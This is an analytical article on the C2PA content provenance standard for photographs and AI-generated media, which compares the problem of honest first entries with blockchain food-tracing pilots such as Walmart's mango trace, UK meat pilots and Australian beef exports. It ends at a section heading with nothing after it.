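# The entry-point honesty problem in content provenance for AI-generated media

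## How signatures and watermarks record where media came from

Content provenance is information about where a piece of media came from and what people or programs have done to it since. The main open standard for recording it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a non-profit hosted by the Linux Foundation. Both the coalition and its standard are called C2PA. A camera, editing program or AI image generator that follows the standard attaches a block of signed statements, called a manifest, to each file it produces. The public name for these records is Content Credentials.

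The C2PA standard covers photographs, video, audio, PDFs and office documents. The current version is 2.4, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). Support has grown widespread, at least nominally, with more than 500 members and over 6,000 affiliates, according to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026).

Watermarking instead hides a signal in the pixels or sound itself, and some AI companies use it to mark what their models generate. C2PA's standard also allows watermarks as a backup for the signed record.

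### From shutter to social feed

In its guidance for implementers, C2PA follows a photograph by a photojournalist called Alice, whose camera and editing software both support the standard. Such cameras exist, including those that use Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* to sign a picture at the moment of capture, though as of December 2026 Sony's system works only for still images.

When Alice presses the shutter, the camera computes a hash of the image, which is a short code that a fixed formula derives from the image's bytes. C2PA recommends the formula SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long regardless of the photograph's size. The same bytes always give the same hash, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given hash.

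The camera then writes the manifest. In the example in C2PA's technical specification (C2PA, 2026), the manifest of a new photograph holds a thumbnail, camera details, the GPS position and the hash. C2PA calls each of these an assertion. The camera lists the assertions in a structure called the claim, signs the claim, and embeds the whole manifest in the JPEG file.

The manifest sits inside the file whose hash it contains, so the hash has to skip the manifest's own bytes. C2PA lists the parts to leave out and hashes everything else. The traditional method was to list the parts to include, but C2PA found that this would have let someone add material that changed the picture without changing the hash. The resulting link between manifest and file is called a hard binding. Every standard manifest must have one, and it fails if any protected byte changes.

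A digital signature protects the manifest using two mathematically related keys. The camera keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute the signature from the claim. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has altered the claim since. Because the claim refers to each assertion by its hash, and one assertion contains the hash of the picture, a single signature covers the claim, the assertions and the picture.

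A public key doesn't identify who holds the matching private key, so the camera also supplies a certificate. This is a short signed document in which an outside organisation, called a certificate authority, states that the key belongs to a particular signer. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check that a bank's site is genuine. C2PA keeps a trust list of the certificate authorities it accepts, which all validators (the programs that check manifests) must recognise. An older list is also still in use. According to the *Interim trust list* page from the Content Authenticity Initiative, a partner organisation of C2PA, the older list has taken no new certificates since 1 January 2026, but validators may still use it if they keep its signers separate from those on the official list.

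C2PA (2025) explained in an answer to its critics that the certificate also carries an assurance level, a grade for how well the signing product protects its key and its inputs. A certificate authority assigns this grade after looking at the product's design and its state when the certificate is issued.

The signature on Alice's photograph belongs to the camera, because version 2.0 of the C2PA standard, released in January 2024, narrowed the trust model to hardware and software. The signature does not establish that Alice took the picture, although extensions to the standard let photographers add their identity. The standard also separates assertions in the manifest that the signer created from those it gathered from elsewhere, and attributes only the created ones to the signer.

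If the camera is online, it can also add a trusted time stamp to the manifest, which is a signed statement from an outside service that this exact file and manifest existed at a given moment. Certificates expire, and an authority can also withdraw one early (revocation). The time stamp lets a validator check, years later, whether the camera signed while its certificate was still valid. If the camera was offline, the stamp can be added afterwards, provided the certificate has not yet expired.

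Alice now opens the photograph in her editing program and brightens part of it. The program keeps the camera's manifest unchanged and adds a second one, with a hash of the new pixels, a list of the edits and a pointer to the original. C2PA calls an earlier file used to make the current one an ingredient. The edited file contains the camera's manifest but usually not the original pixels, and without them later recipients can't recompute the first hash. They rely instead on the editing program, which checks that hash when it opens the photograph and records the result in its own manifest.

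The history can also have gaps. If Alice had cropped the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, no manifest would record the crop. C2PA accepts this in its explainer, and says that the next program to sign the file implicitly attests to the missing step.

A news publisher licenses the photograph, builds it into a larger image and signs a third manifest. When someone opens the published file in a validator, the software automatically tests the signature with the public key, traces the certificate to an authority on the trust list, and recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the latest manifest. C2PA's deployment guidance describes the possible results roughly as follows.

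| Result | What the validator has found | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | Signature and hash both match | Who the signer is; the certificate may come from outside the trust list |
| Trusted | Both match, and the signer is on the trust list | Whether the signed statements were true |
| No Content Credentials found | Nothing to check | Whether the file never had a manifest or has lost it |

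The photograph is then posted to a social media platform that, in C2PA's example, does not support the standard. The platform resizes the picture and shows a copy with no manifest. This loss is called stripping, whether accidental or deliberate, and C2PA warns implementers that it may be routine on platforms that were not built for the standard. Screenshots also remove the manifest. Even if the manifest had survived, resizing would have changed the bytes and broken the hard binding, and the hash mismatch would look the same as if a forger had changed a face. A platform that supports the standard can avoid this by signing its own manifest that records the resizing.

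### Finding a lost record again

If a manifest is stripped from a file, C2PA's soft binding offers a way to look it up from the content itself. One form of soft binding is a watermark that carries an identifier. The other is a fingerprint, a short code computed from how the picture looks or the recording sounds. Unlike a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint should stay nearly the same after small changes, so that a resized copy still matches the original in a database.

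In Alice's case the publisher computed a soft binding before signing, and put a copy of the manifest in a repository that a consortium of news providers maintains. A reader who sees the bare picture on social media submits it through a browser plug-in, which computes the soft binding. The service returns the matching image with its manifest, and the reader compares the two pictures by eye. C2PA recommends this comparison for fingerprint searches because the matching is approximate. The arrangement also depends on somebody having stored the manifest and on the reader being curious enough to ask.

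The same lookup can expose a swapped manifest. In another of C2PA's scenarios, a man strips the manifest from an old video of civil unrest, attaches one he signed himself, and passes the video off as recent. His manifest has no technical fault. A news producer who searches the repository finds the original manifest, sees that its time stamp is earlier, and rejects the video.

Soft bindings are weaker evidence than hard ones. C2PA notes that a watermark can hold only a little data, and that people can sometimes remove or fake one. For example, someone might copy a watermark from one picture into another so that the wrong manifest turns up. To guard against this, C2PA suggests storing a fingerprint in the manifest and comparing it with the watermarked picture. Experiments can measure how often watermarks survive ordinary handling and deliberate attack.

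AI-generated pictures go through the same steps as Alice's photograph, with the image generator in place of the camera. The main difference is one field of the manifest, which records whether the content came from a capture device, a human editor or a trained model. Newer parts of the standard can also record the prompt or which region of an image AI altered. A generator's watermark doesn't need a manifest if it only has to show that a certain company's model made the picture.

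### What C2PA promises

According to C2PA's explainer, Content Credentials let people check whether provenance information is well-formed, free from tampering and tied to the right file, and whether its signer is on a known trust list. They do not establish whether that information is true, and C2PA says that "provenance information alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true". The coalition wants the records to be used alongside fact-checking and media literacy, and says they are not a cure-all for misinformation.

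C2PA words its disclaimers more carefully than its terminology. It defines "authenticity" as a set of facts that software can verify cryptographically as free from tampering. Most people use the word more broadly, and may well take an authentic photograph to be one that shows what really happened. The explainer also describes a badge indicating that a picture and its provenance are "authentic and intact". A reader who has not seen the definition could easily read more into that badge than the coalition claims.

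C2PA's security considerations state that signatures and hashes offer no protection against someone deleting a manifest completely. They make changes to a manifest detectable, and soft bindings may help recover a deleted one, but nothing keeps it attached to the media. The standard is also optional, so a manifest may be missing for many innocent reasons. C2PA's advice on such media is not quite consistent. Its explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without Content Credentials, and warns against drawing conclusions from their absence, while its deployment guidance of July 2026 tells organisations to treat such content cautiously. The explainer's answer seems safer for now because so few products are certified. C2PA opened its product testing programme in June 2025 and had passed 54 products from 31 companies by 14 May 2026. Makers of other products can still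 claim to follow the standard without certification.

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, outside researchers Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) argue that the specifications fall short of even their stated goals.

### The entry point

The entry point is the moment and place at which a fact about the world first goes into the record, before any cryptography applies. For Alice's photograph, it is when the camera turns light into data and writes down its location. The editing program has its own entry point, when it lists the changes Alice made. Entry-point honesty is the question of whether the information recorded there is true, as distinct from whether anyone alters it later. Even when the cryptography works perfectly, a signature preserves a wrong GPS position as faithfully as a correct one.

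C2PA has published security considerations since version 1.0 of the standard, and they describe the main ways a signed record can fail. In one, a device signs something false. For example, an attacker might feed invented data to a camera's processor in place of what came through the lens, and the camera would sign it as a photograph. Genuine cameras have signed false images.

A signature can also be accurate and still mislead. C2PA gives the example of photographing a picture on a high-definition television. The camera did capture that light at that moment, so every assertion in the manifest may be correct, but a viewer who takes the result for a direct photograph of the event on the screen is mistaken. Capturing displayed or played media with a second device is called re-recording. Some manufacturers now try to detect it, and Sony offers a check that the subject was three-dimensional rather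 than a flat screen.

The remaining failure is stripping, in which the record, even an honest one, is lost before anyone reads it. The viewer then gets no information, which is less harmful than false information with a trusted signature. But stripping still matters a good deal for AI-generated media. An image generator can truthfully record that a picture is synthetic, but anyone who wants to pass it off as a photograph only has to remove the manifest. This is the main reason to ask whether watermarks last longer.

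Food and commodity tracing schemes faced the entry-point problem earlier. Someone at a farm or dock wrote down what a product was, and a tamper-evident record carried that entry to the buyer. These schemes are a useful comparison because a laboratory can often test the product independently and so catch a false entry that the record has preserved intact.

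## Theory: why a secure record does not make its first entry true

A dealer who lands cheap fish can enter the name of an expensive species into a tracing system, and the system will preserve that false entry as securely as a true one.

Economists and engineers have studied this problem mainly in connection with blockchains, which are databases shared by many computers and designed so that nobody can secretly change an old entry. Companies hoped to use them to track food, medicines and minerals from producer to buyer. The arguments also apply to signed photographs because they concern what happens before a record is made, regardless of the technology that protects it afterwards.

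### Garbage in, garbage out

The oldest version of the argument is the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out", which goes back to the punch-card era, according to *The hype around blockchain is marred by one lingering question*, on the trade news site Supply Chain Dive. People were applying it to blockchains by October 2017, the date of the MIT Sustainable Supply Chain Lab's *Blockchain's Garbage-In, Garbage-Out Challenge*. Babich and Hilary (2020) later gave it a place in academic research on supply chains. Their paper, *Distributed Ledgers and Operations*, lists five strengths of blockchains and five corresponding weaknesses, and "garbage in, garbage out" is the weakness that corresponds to validation.

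Matt Higginson, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, told Supply Chain Dive that the procedure by which a blockchain network agrees on a new entry "verifies who provided the data, but not the 'what'". In the Institute of Food Technologists' *Verifying Supply Chain Data*, Thomas Burke repeats a common joke that blockchain turns a lie into a verified lie. *Garbage In Garbage Out* (Powell, Foth and colleagues, 2021) warns that data on a blockchain "may simply be immutable garbage", drawing on a project that traced beef exports from Australia to China.

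A secure record may make people too trusting. Caldarelli (2020), in *Understanding the Blockchain Oracle Problem*, worried that shoppers might trust producers they would have rejected based on past experience. C2PA's "authentic" badge carries a similar risk.

Sealed records can still be useful. Higginson said that industry experts put the share of faulty data in supply chain systems at 35% to 40%, and thought that blockchains might improve on this because each entry has a known author. According to Smith School of Business' *Yes Blockchain Does Have a Kryptonite*, Pimentel and colleagues held 28 interviews with users and providers of supply-chain blockchains and similarly found that the shared record helps accountability, but only if somebody checks what goes in. They give the example of a mine that wants to hide its mistreatment of workers.

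### The oracle problem

Blockchain engineers ran into the same problem when they tried to write smart contracts, which are programs that pay out automatically when a condition is met. The condition may be an event in the world, such as a death that triggers a will. But all the computers in the network have to reach the same result, and they might not if each one looked up the answer for itself. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, thought this could split the chain into rival versions.

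On 25 July 2011 Mike Hearn, an early Bitcoin developer, described a way around this on the Bitcoin wiki. The network would rely on an "oracle", an outside server that signs a transaction when the condition is true. *Before Ethereum. The Origin and Evolution of Blockchain Oracles* (Caldarelli, 2023) pieces this history together from interviews, emails and forum posts. Caldarelli had earlier traced the phrase "the oracle problem" to a Reddit post by a user called Dalovindj.

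An oracle brings back what blockchains were supposed to remove, a party that everybody has to trust. Caldarelli credits the writer Andreas Antonopoulos with observing that such a system can fail in two ways. An honest oracle can pass on data that somebody has already falsified, or the oracle can malfunction or cheat even though the data is good. A signing camera is an oracle in this sense and has both weaknesses. Someone can put a false scene in front of a working camera, or tamper with the camera itself.

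In a supply chain, the oracle usually belongs to the company whose goods the system traces, which Caldarelli calls a substantial conflict of interest. Universities that register degrees on a blockchain likewise vouch for their own entries. If a student has bought a degree, the certificate will still show as authentic, so an employer still relies on the university's reputation. That may be adequate for a good university, or for a newspaper that signs its own photographs.

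One response is to have sensors write the record instead of people. Burke points out that the question then becomes whether the device is secure and correctly set up, rather than whether the user is truthful. C2PA made much the same tradeoff when it narrowed its trust model to hardware and software. The tradeoff may be a good one because a camera has no motive to deceive, but its owner may have one and physically controls the camera.

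The trade also makes it harder to know who is to blame. *Cool, But What About Oracles?* (2024), a paper on blockchains in accounting, points out that a signature may be traceable to a key but not to a person who takes responsibility for the data. A camera that signs without naming its owner protects both forgers and photographers who work in dangerous places.

### The last mile

In *Some simple economics of the blockchain*, Catalini and Gans (2020) argue that a blockchain reduces the cost of verifying facts that begin as digital records, such as who owns a bitcoin, almost to zero. When the record describes something offline, what they call "last mile" costs remain, and here they cite a 2018 article by Catherine Tucker and Catalini. Connecting a digital record to an actual person, for instance, is as expensive with a blockchain as with older methods.

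They also explain that the last mile is cheap only when the offline attributes are easy to capture and expensive to alter or fake. Their example is diamonds, whose physical properties the company Everledger records and uses as a fingerprint while the stones change hands. Most goods are harder to identify this way. Higginson notes that a manufacturer can stamp a cryptographic key into an engine part but can't easily do the same to a tomato. *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for blockchain-based business applications* (2022) states more generally that there is no secure and stable way to tie a physical object to a blockchain.

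Photographs pass half of this test. Once the file exists, its hash identifies it better than any tag identifies a tomato. But the hash can't show whether the scene in front of the lens was real. The light a camera captures is easy to fake, because a forger can photograph a sharp enough screen showing any scene they want.

Catalini and Gans argue that as digital checks get cheaper, anything that improves offline checks becomes more valuable. For photographs, that means evidence connecting the file to the event, such as depth readings, other witnesses' pictures, or a reporter's phone call to the scene. Burke similarly says that nearly all fact-checking about food depends on whether someone can corroborate the data independently.

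### When honest entry pays

Independent checks cost money, so nobody checks everything. Whether people enter the truth therefore depends partly on what happens to the few liars who get caught. The economist Gary Becker observed in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that lawmakers don't take obedience for granted and spend resources on catching offenders. Stigler built on Becker's work in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), calculating that a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters, to a first approximation, as much as a $100 fine that is certain.

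Let G be the gain from lying, p the chance of being caught and F the penalty. A liar who gets caught ends up with G − F, and one who escapes keeps G. For someone who is indifferent to risk, the average result is G − pF. Honest entry therefore pays only if

p × F ≥ G.

Suppose a false label earns 100 a tonne and inspectors check 2% of loads. The penalty must then reach 100 ÷ 0.02 = 5,000 a tonne, or fifty times the gain. This assumes that inspectors recognise every false load they check. If they miss half, the penalty must double to 10,000. Confiscating the 100 as well would only reduce the required penalty from 5,000 to 4,900.

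Lippert, Zorn and Dabbert (2016) give a fuller version for organic farms in *Optimizing Inspection Strategies to Enforce Organic Farming Standards*. In their model, a farmer who breaks a rule saves the cost of complying with it but risks a fine and the loss of future profits. The farmer compares the saving with the sum of the fine and the lost profits, multiplied by the chance of detection and by the chance that detection leads to a sanction. Future profits fall because a farmer who can no longer sell produce as organic loses the higher price for months or years. In the example above, a fine of 500 would be enough if exclusion from the market cost another 4,500.

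The model also allows for farmers who comply because it feels right, whatever the odds. But Lippert and colleagues exclude the "hit and run" seller, who passes off ordinary produce as organic and then disappears. That seller has no future profits to lose, so only the fine could deter them, and somebody would have to find them to collect it.

Stigler gives two reasons why a regulator should not set enormous penalties to save on inspections. Some of the people punished will be innocent, and very harsh penalties for small offences remove the reason to avoid large ones. A thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take five thousand. Penalties and the chance of detection therefore have to rise with the size of the offence.

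Repeated cheating also raises the chance of being caught. If each false load has a 2% chance of being caught, a dealer who ships 50 of them has about a 64% chance of being caught at least once. Stigler saw that this gives criminals a reason to make a few large attempts instead of many small ones. A dishonest fish dealer usually has to keep cheating to make a living, but a forger may need only one convincing photograph in the week before an election.

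### What a credential is worth as evidence

Viewers don't usually know how often anyone checks cameras or punishes forgers. They see whether a picture has a credential and have to decide how much that should change their minds. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a picture is real after seeing some evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how common the evidence is among real pictures divided by how common it is among fakes.

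"Real" here means only that a camera photographed the scene directly. A staged scene therefore counts as real, and so does an old photograph with a false caption.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of real photographs and 0.01% of fakes carry a valid camera credential. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100, so a credential multiplies the odds that a picture is real by 100. A viewer who began at even odds should now be about 99% confident that it is real. A viewer who found the picture very surprising and began at 1,000 to 1 against should still put the odds at 10 to 1 against.

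In this example, a missing credential is almost no evidence that a photograph is fake. Credentials are missing from 99% of real photographs and 99.99% of fakes, so the likelihood ratio is 0.99. A viewer who thought a photograph was 50% likely to be real should lower that to about 49.75%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a C2PA manifest as evidence when present and "silent when absent", which fits these numbers.

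A missing credential tells a viewer little today because few real photographs carry one, but that could change. If 95% of real photographs carried a credential and nearly all fakes did not, a fake would be about 20 times as likely as a real photograph to lack one. A viewer who began 50% confident that a picture was real should then drop below 5% on finding no credential. Four cases show how the two inferences differ.

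| Case | Real photographs that arrive with a credential | Fakes that arrive with one | Presence multiplies odds of "real" by | Absence multiplies them by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few cameras sign | 1% | 0.01% | 100 | 0.99 |
| Nearly all cameras sign | 95% | 0.01% | 9,500 | 0.05 |
| Nearly all sign, but forgers get credentials for a tenth of fakes | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 0.06 |
| Nearly all sign, but platforms strip nine files in ten | 9.5% | 0.001% | 9,500 | 0.91 |

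Devices that sign fakes weaken the inference from a credential's presence to authenticity. A forger doesn't need to forge a signature, which *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) correctly describes as computationally infeasible, because a genuine camera can sign a fake. The second column of percentages therefore counts every fake with a valid signature, including those signed by genuine cameras. The inference is fragile when few cameras sign. At 1% coverage, forgers need credentials for only 1% of fakes to bring the ratio down to 1, at which point a credential gives the viewer no evidence about authenticity.

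Stripping makes a missing credential weaker evidence against a picture. The surviving credentials are as trustworthy as before, provided that platforms strip real and fake pictures at the same rate. If cameras signed 95% of real photographs and platforms stripped half of them, a missing credential would count less than 2 to 1 against a picture. Getting back to 20 to 1 would require almost every camera to sign and almost every platform to keep the record. *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, by Microsoft researchers, makes the broader point that the usefulness of provenance signals will depend on how the wider ecosystem adopts and governs them.

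If coverage became high enough that viewers distrusted pictures without credentials, someone could also discredit a genuine photograph by removing its manifest. This would achieve little today, because so many genuine pictures have no credential. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) covers a wider class of "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content appear synthetic or synthetic content appear authentic.

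Another difficulty with the 0.01% figure is that it is an average over all fakes, most of which are jokes or cheap advertisements that nobody would go to much trouble to get signed. Under the incentive condition, a forger will get a fake signed when the value the credential adds to it outweighs the money, effort and expected punishment involved. Caldarelli makes a similar argument about oracles, that the more a smart contract is worth, the greater the incentive to corrupt its data source.

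So the forgery rate should be highest for the fakes that matter most. Suppose that 10% of fakes meant to swing an election carried valid credentials, and 1% of real photographs of the same kind did. A valid credential would then be ten times as likely on a fake as on a real photograph, so it would be evidence against the picture. Nobody knows the true rates, and this case may be extreme. But a ratio calculated from ordinary pictures could badly mislead a court or an election office. Forgers also have more reason to forge credentials as viewers come to trust them.

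This complicates the advice in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) to concentrate provenance on high-stakes material such as official announcements, election information and legal evidence, because forgers have the most to gain there. The advice still seems sound for a different reason. An election office can sign every notice it issues and publish them all on its own site, where no platform strips the signatures. The share of its notices that are signed could approach 100% long before the share of photographs in general does, and a missing signature would then be strong evidence of a fake.

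### Where the comparison with goods holds

The main failures of commodity tracing each have a counterpart in signed media.

| Commodity tracing | Signed media | What a check of the record finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False declaration: a producer enters ordinary grain as organic | Dishonest device: a camera signs data that never came through its lens | A valid record of a false statement |
| Substitution under a genuine tag: cheap fish travels under a tag issued for a better one | Re-recording: a genuine camera photographs a screen | A valid record that the buyer or viewer applies to the wrong thing |
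| Lost label: honest goods arrive without their papers | Stripping: an honest picture arrives without its manifest | Nothing, as with goods or pictures that never had a record |

The hard binding gives signed media one advantage over tagged fish, since no one can move a manifest to another file as they could move a tag to another fish. Substitution therefore has to happen earlier, in front of the lens, or later, when someone strips the manifest and attaches a new one.

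In other ways, goods are easier to check. A laboratory can test grain months after the farmer describes it, but a photographed event is over in a moment. Other pictures or witnesses, if any exist, may confirm it, but no routine test can do so.

Goods also come in limited quantities. A farm cannot honestly sell more organic grain than its fields produce, so an auditor who compares sales with output may notice a surplus. Photographs can be copied without limit, so a large number of signed pictures doesn't show that any of them is false.

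Honest sellers also have a reason to keep the paperwork, because buyers pay less for grain that nobody can show to be organic. A picture can spread just as far without a manifest, so the person who posts it has little reason to keep one.

The last difference is that sellers of goods want to be paid, so somebody usually knows who they are. The person who uploads a fake is often unknown and may have no business or reputation to protect, much like the hit-and-run seller Lippert and colleagues left out of their model. Better detection does little to deter such a person, because F in the incentive condition is close to zero.

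## Field pilots: what food and commodity tracing schemes measured

From 2016 onwards, retailers, regulators and universities tested tracing systems on real food. A pilot follows one product from producer to buyer for a few weeks or months, usually with a handful of willing firms. Most of these pilots kept their records on a blockchain.

### Walmart's mangoes and pork

In the best-known test, Frank Yiannas, then Walmart's vice president of food safety, asked his team to trace a package of sliced mangoes back to its source, which took 6 days, 18 hours and 26 minutes, according to The Counter's *Why blockchain won’t fix food safety—yet*. Walmart and IBM then recorded mangoes on a blockchain for 30 days as the fruit travelled from Mexico to US stores. With those records, the same trace took 2.2 seconds. The pilot involved 16 farms, two packing houses, three brokers, two import warehouses and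 a processing plant, and it covered 23 lots, or batches that share a code.

The second trace was about 266,000 times faster, but the two times measure different work. In the first exercise, people had to get records from several companies, many of them on paper. Food companies traditionally know only their direct suppliers and customers, so an investigator has to go back one firm at a time. In the second exercise, a computer looked up records that the companies had already put in one place, and the 2.2 seconds leave out the hours they spent uploading them. An ordinary shared database would probably have been about as fast, but the pilot didn't compare the blockchain with one.

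Faster tracing still helps with the problem Walmart wanted to solve. *Food Traceability on Blockchain* (Kamath, 2018) describes a 2006 outbreak of E. coli in spinach, in which US health officials took almost two weeks to trace the contamination to one supplier, one day's production and one lot. Meanwhile, shops and restaurants stopped selling spinach altogether. Slow tracing does a lot of damage in an outbreak even if every record is true. The mango pilot also showed that the fruit spent three days between the customs broker and the processor, and shortening that wait could add a day or more to its shelf life.

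For the first entries, people along the chain mostly uploaded images of existing paper food safety audits and certificates. IBM and Walmart chose this to spare suppliers extra work, but any mistake on the paper went into the permanent record. According to Kamath, Walmart required data including the lot number, pack date, quantity and purchase order number. The harvest date and the supplier's identifier were optional. These fields are enough to follow a box through a warehouse, but they record little about how the fruit was grown.

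IBM's vice president of food safety, Brigid McDermott, told The Counter that "initially, the data will not be any cleaner than it is today", but she expected it to improve as more people saw it and noticed errors. Yiannas thought that people who knew there was a record would behave better. Mitchell Weinberg, founder of the food fraud investigation firm Inscatech, disagreed, because people who adulterate food are skilled at hiding it and nobody was validating the entries.

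Yiannas and Weinberg are partly talking about different things. A signed, permanent record should make punishment more likely once fraud is detected, because the cheat can't deny having made the entry. It does much less to make detection more likely, because someone still has to find out that the spice in the bottle isn't what the label says. Neither The Counter nor Kamath describes anyone in the pilot comparing the entries with the fruit.

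Walmart's other pilot followed pork in China from a single supplier to stores, and machines made more of the entries. Farm staff tagged every pig with a bar code, while radio tags and cameras recorded the animals' movements. Cameras also filmed production in the slaughterhouse. Sensors in the trucks logged temperature, humidity and position, and sent an alert if a container got too warm.

Sensors like these prevent one kind of false entry, since a driver can no longer write down a temperature that the truck never had. But a temperature reading doesn't show whose pig is in the truck, and a tag shows only its own location. The cameras could provide better evidence if somebody watches the footage. It is hard to know how much of this equipment the pilot used, because Kamath doesn't clearly separate what the system did from what it could do. The study drew on conversations with McDermott and Yiannas,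 and IBM is a paying member of the institute that funded it.

### Inspectors and certificates

The UK's Food Standards Agency ran two meat pilots in 2018 and early 2019, which cost about £300,000 in total. Official inspectors and vets, rather than the firms selling the meat, supplied much of the information.

The beef pilot recorded signs of disease that inspectors found in slaughtered animals, listing each finding under the animal's ear tag number. The law requires that farmers be told of these findings. Dovecote Park, Dunbia and ABP, three of the largest meat processors supplying British retailers, took part. The abattoirs liked being able to control who saw their data. The system also made it easier to trace an animal to the farm where it was born, which was almost never the farm that had fattened it for slaughter.

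An inspector's finding is a better first entry than a seller's declaration, because the inspector has examined the carcass and gains nothing by passing it. However, the pilot's record ended at the abattoir and included nothing about hauliers or retailers. In the 2013 horsemeat scandal, dishonest traders passed off horsemeat as beef after that point in the supply chain.

In the pork pilot, the agency worked with the processor Cranswick on the health certificates required for pork to enter China. The system gathered information from the processor and its official vets so that the vet signing the certificate could spot problems sooner. The agency thought the system could also link each inspection to supporting evidence, such as photographs of the inspected animals. A second person could use a photograph to check the vet's entry only if they could trust the photograph, so the entry-point problem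 would move from the certificate to the camera.

Garrick Hileman, an outside reviewer, assessed both pilots for the agency. He found that the difficult parts were the rules and relationships around the technology, such as who may see which data, what each field means, who settles disputes, and how different companies' systems work together. The technology itself was not hard to implement. Participants worried about unknown costs and about competitors seeing sensitive information. They also wanted a neutral body in charge. The agency concluded that a regulator like itself should take part in such a body but not run it.

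These findings are useful for planning a larger system, but they are opinions and lessons, not measurements. The agency describes the benefits without giving a trace time or an error rate. It includes data quality among its lessons mainly as something that could slow adoption.

The 2017 Dutch pilot was smaller still. Wageningen University & Research and the research organisation TNO chose organic table grapes that South African growers export to Europe, and TNO built a proof of concept, a program that shows an idea can work. Christopher Brewster, the TNO scientist who took part, told Reporters Online that blockchain had become a hype and people expected it to solve all the world's problems. CIMMYT's *FIB use case 1*, an entry in a catalogue of agricultural data projects, still lists the grape application as a proof of concept.

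Organic grapes are a hard case for tracing schemes because nobody can see whether a grape is organic, so the buyer relies on a certificate. This is different from measuring pesticide residue. Wageningen University & Research's *Making the food chain blockchain-ready* observes that most pilot blockchains hold meta-information about food, mostly statements about the product, instead of detailed measurements.

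### Beef from Australia to China

*Garbage In Garbage Out* takes the entry-point problem more seriously than most. Powell, who co-wrote it, also worked for BeefLedger, a Queensland company that joined the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in a project to track beef exports and prevent "fake steak". The first shipment, three tonnes of beef, was packed in Casino, New South Wales, in December 2018, according to *No mistaking Australian steak* (2018). QUT's *BeefLedger Blockchain* lists $1 million in funding over two years. The plan combined sensors, tamper-resistant packaging and apps for shoppers.

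Powell and colleagues concluded from the project that putting sensor readings on a blockchain does not fix the usual problems with sensor data. They propose two remedies, based on theoretical reasoning from the beef study rather than on trial results.

One remedy is to aim for common knowledge rather than absolute truth. In logic and game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose a farmer, a truck driver and an abattoir all agree on the record that 40 cattle left the farm on Monday. Each can then act on that number, and none can plausibly deny having accepted it. The network no longer relies on one sensor or firm as its oracle, because the people who were there have to agree on what happened.

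The other remedy is mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules under which self-interested people choose to do what the designer wants. Tracing systems normally collect lag indicators, which record what has already happened, but Powell and colleagues want the data to be a lead indicator of a desired future. For example, a log showing that the beef got too warm is a lag indicator, while a contract that pays the haulier more for keeping it cold gives the haulier a reason to do so on future trips. A related QUT paper, *The blockchain panopticon to secure the beef supply chain*, describes a hypothetical voluntary association in which supply chain firms check one another's compliance with a shared standard.

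In *Integrating On-chain and Off-chain Governance for Supply Chain Transparency and Integrity*, Cao, Powell and colleagues (2021) present prototype software in which a farm registers its cattle and several members of a chosen group must sign later changes to the record. The group decides who may sign and how many signatures are enough. The software also records members' votes on these rules, so outsiders can see who changed them. They describe the signatures as a way to protect data integrity at the entry point, but left implementation with supply chain firms to the next stage. Cao, Foth and colleagues (2022) applied the multi-signature approach to collecting and validating data in a spread-out beef supply chain.

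Co-signing can make lying more expensive. In the earlier example, a false label was worth 100 a tonne, and the penalty had to reach 5,000 before lying stopped being profitable. Suppose three firms must sign, each facing the same 2% risk of detection and the same penalty. A risk-neutral firm will not join in the lie for less than 2% of the penalty, so the gain must cover that amount for all three firms. Lying then stops being profitable once the penalty reaches about 1,667 per firm, because 3 × 0.02 × 1,667 is about 100.

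The calculation assumes that each signer knows the truth and can be punished for hiding it. A truck driver may be able to count cattle but can't tell whether a farmer has given them hormones. If the driver signs whatever appears on the screen, the extra signature adds nothing. Extra signatures also add nothing when they come from firms with the same owner. Rewards can encourage cheating, since a haulier who earns a bonus for cold beef has a new reason to put the thermometer in ice.

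Signed media could use the same idea. If several phones at an event each signed their own pictures, a forger would have to fool or recruit all their owners. As with the beef, this would help only if the witnesses were independent and had seen what they were vouching for.

The beef team also tested a prototype on Chinese consumers. In *Strengthening consumer trust in beef supply chain traceability*, Cao, Powell and colleagues used exploratory, qualitative research with these shoppers and proposed a mechanism for reconciling human and machine records. The study aimed to strengthen shoppers' trust in beef that crosses the border. That trust matters commercially, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because a convincing app would also reassure people about a false record.

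Separate Australian trials show how tracing software can turn one entry into many. Veen (2021), in *Evidence-based digital traceability trials for beef exports to China*, reports on shipments of Macka's Black Angus beef that used a system from the company Aglive. The first three trials ran between November 2019 and March 2020. The system gives every pack, carton, pallet and container its own digital token, linked to a bar code or similar label. In a feature Veen calls the "Russian doll", when a worker scans the largest unit, such as a pallet, the software automatically moves the tokens for everything inside it.

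Scanning pallets instead of individual packs takes far fewer scans, but the record for a single pack can then show a journey during which nobody looked at the pack. If someone swapped a carton inside the pallet, each later scan would add another correct-looking entry for the missing beef.

Veen works for Aglive, and the project looked at one technology and one supply chain. After each trial, the participants discussed what to improve. The main lesson was that the system needed to be easier for people who weren't used to such technology. Macquarie University also interviewed participants about the benefits and barriers they perceived.

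### A Cape Town market and a Pacific fishery

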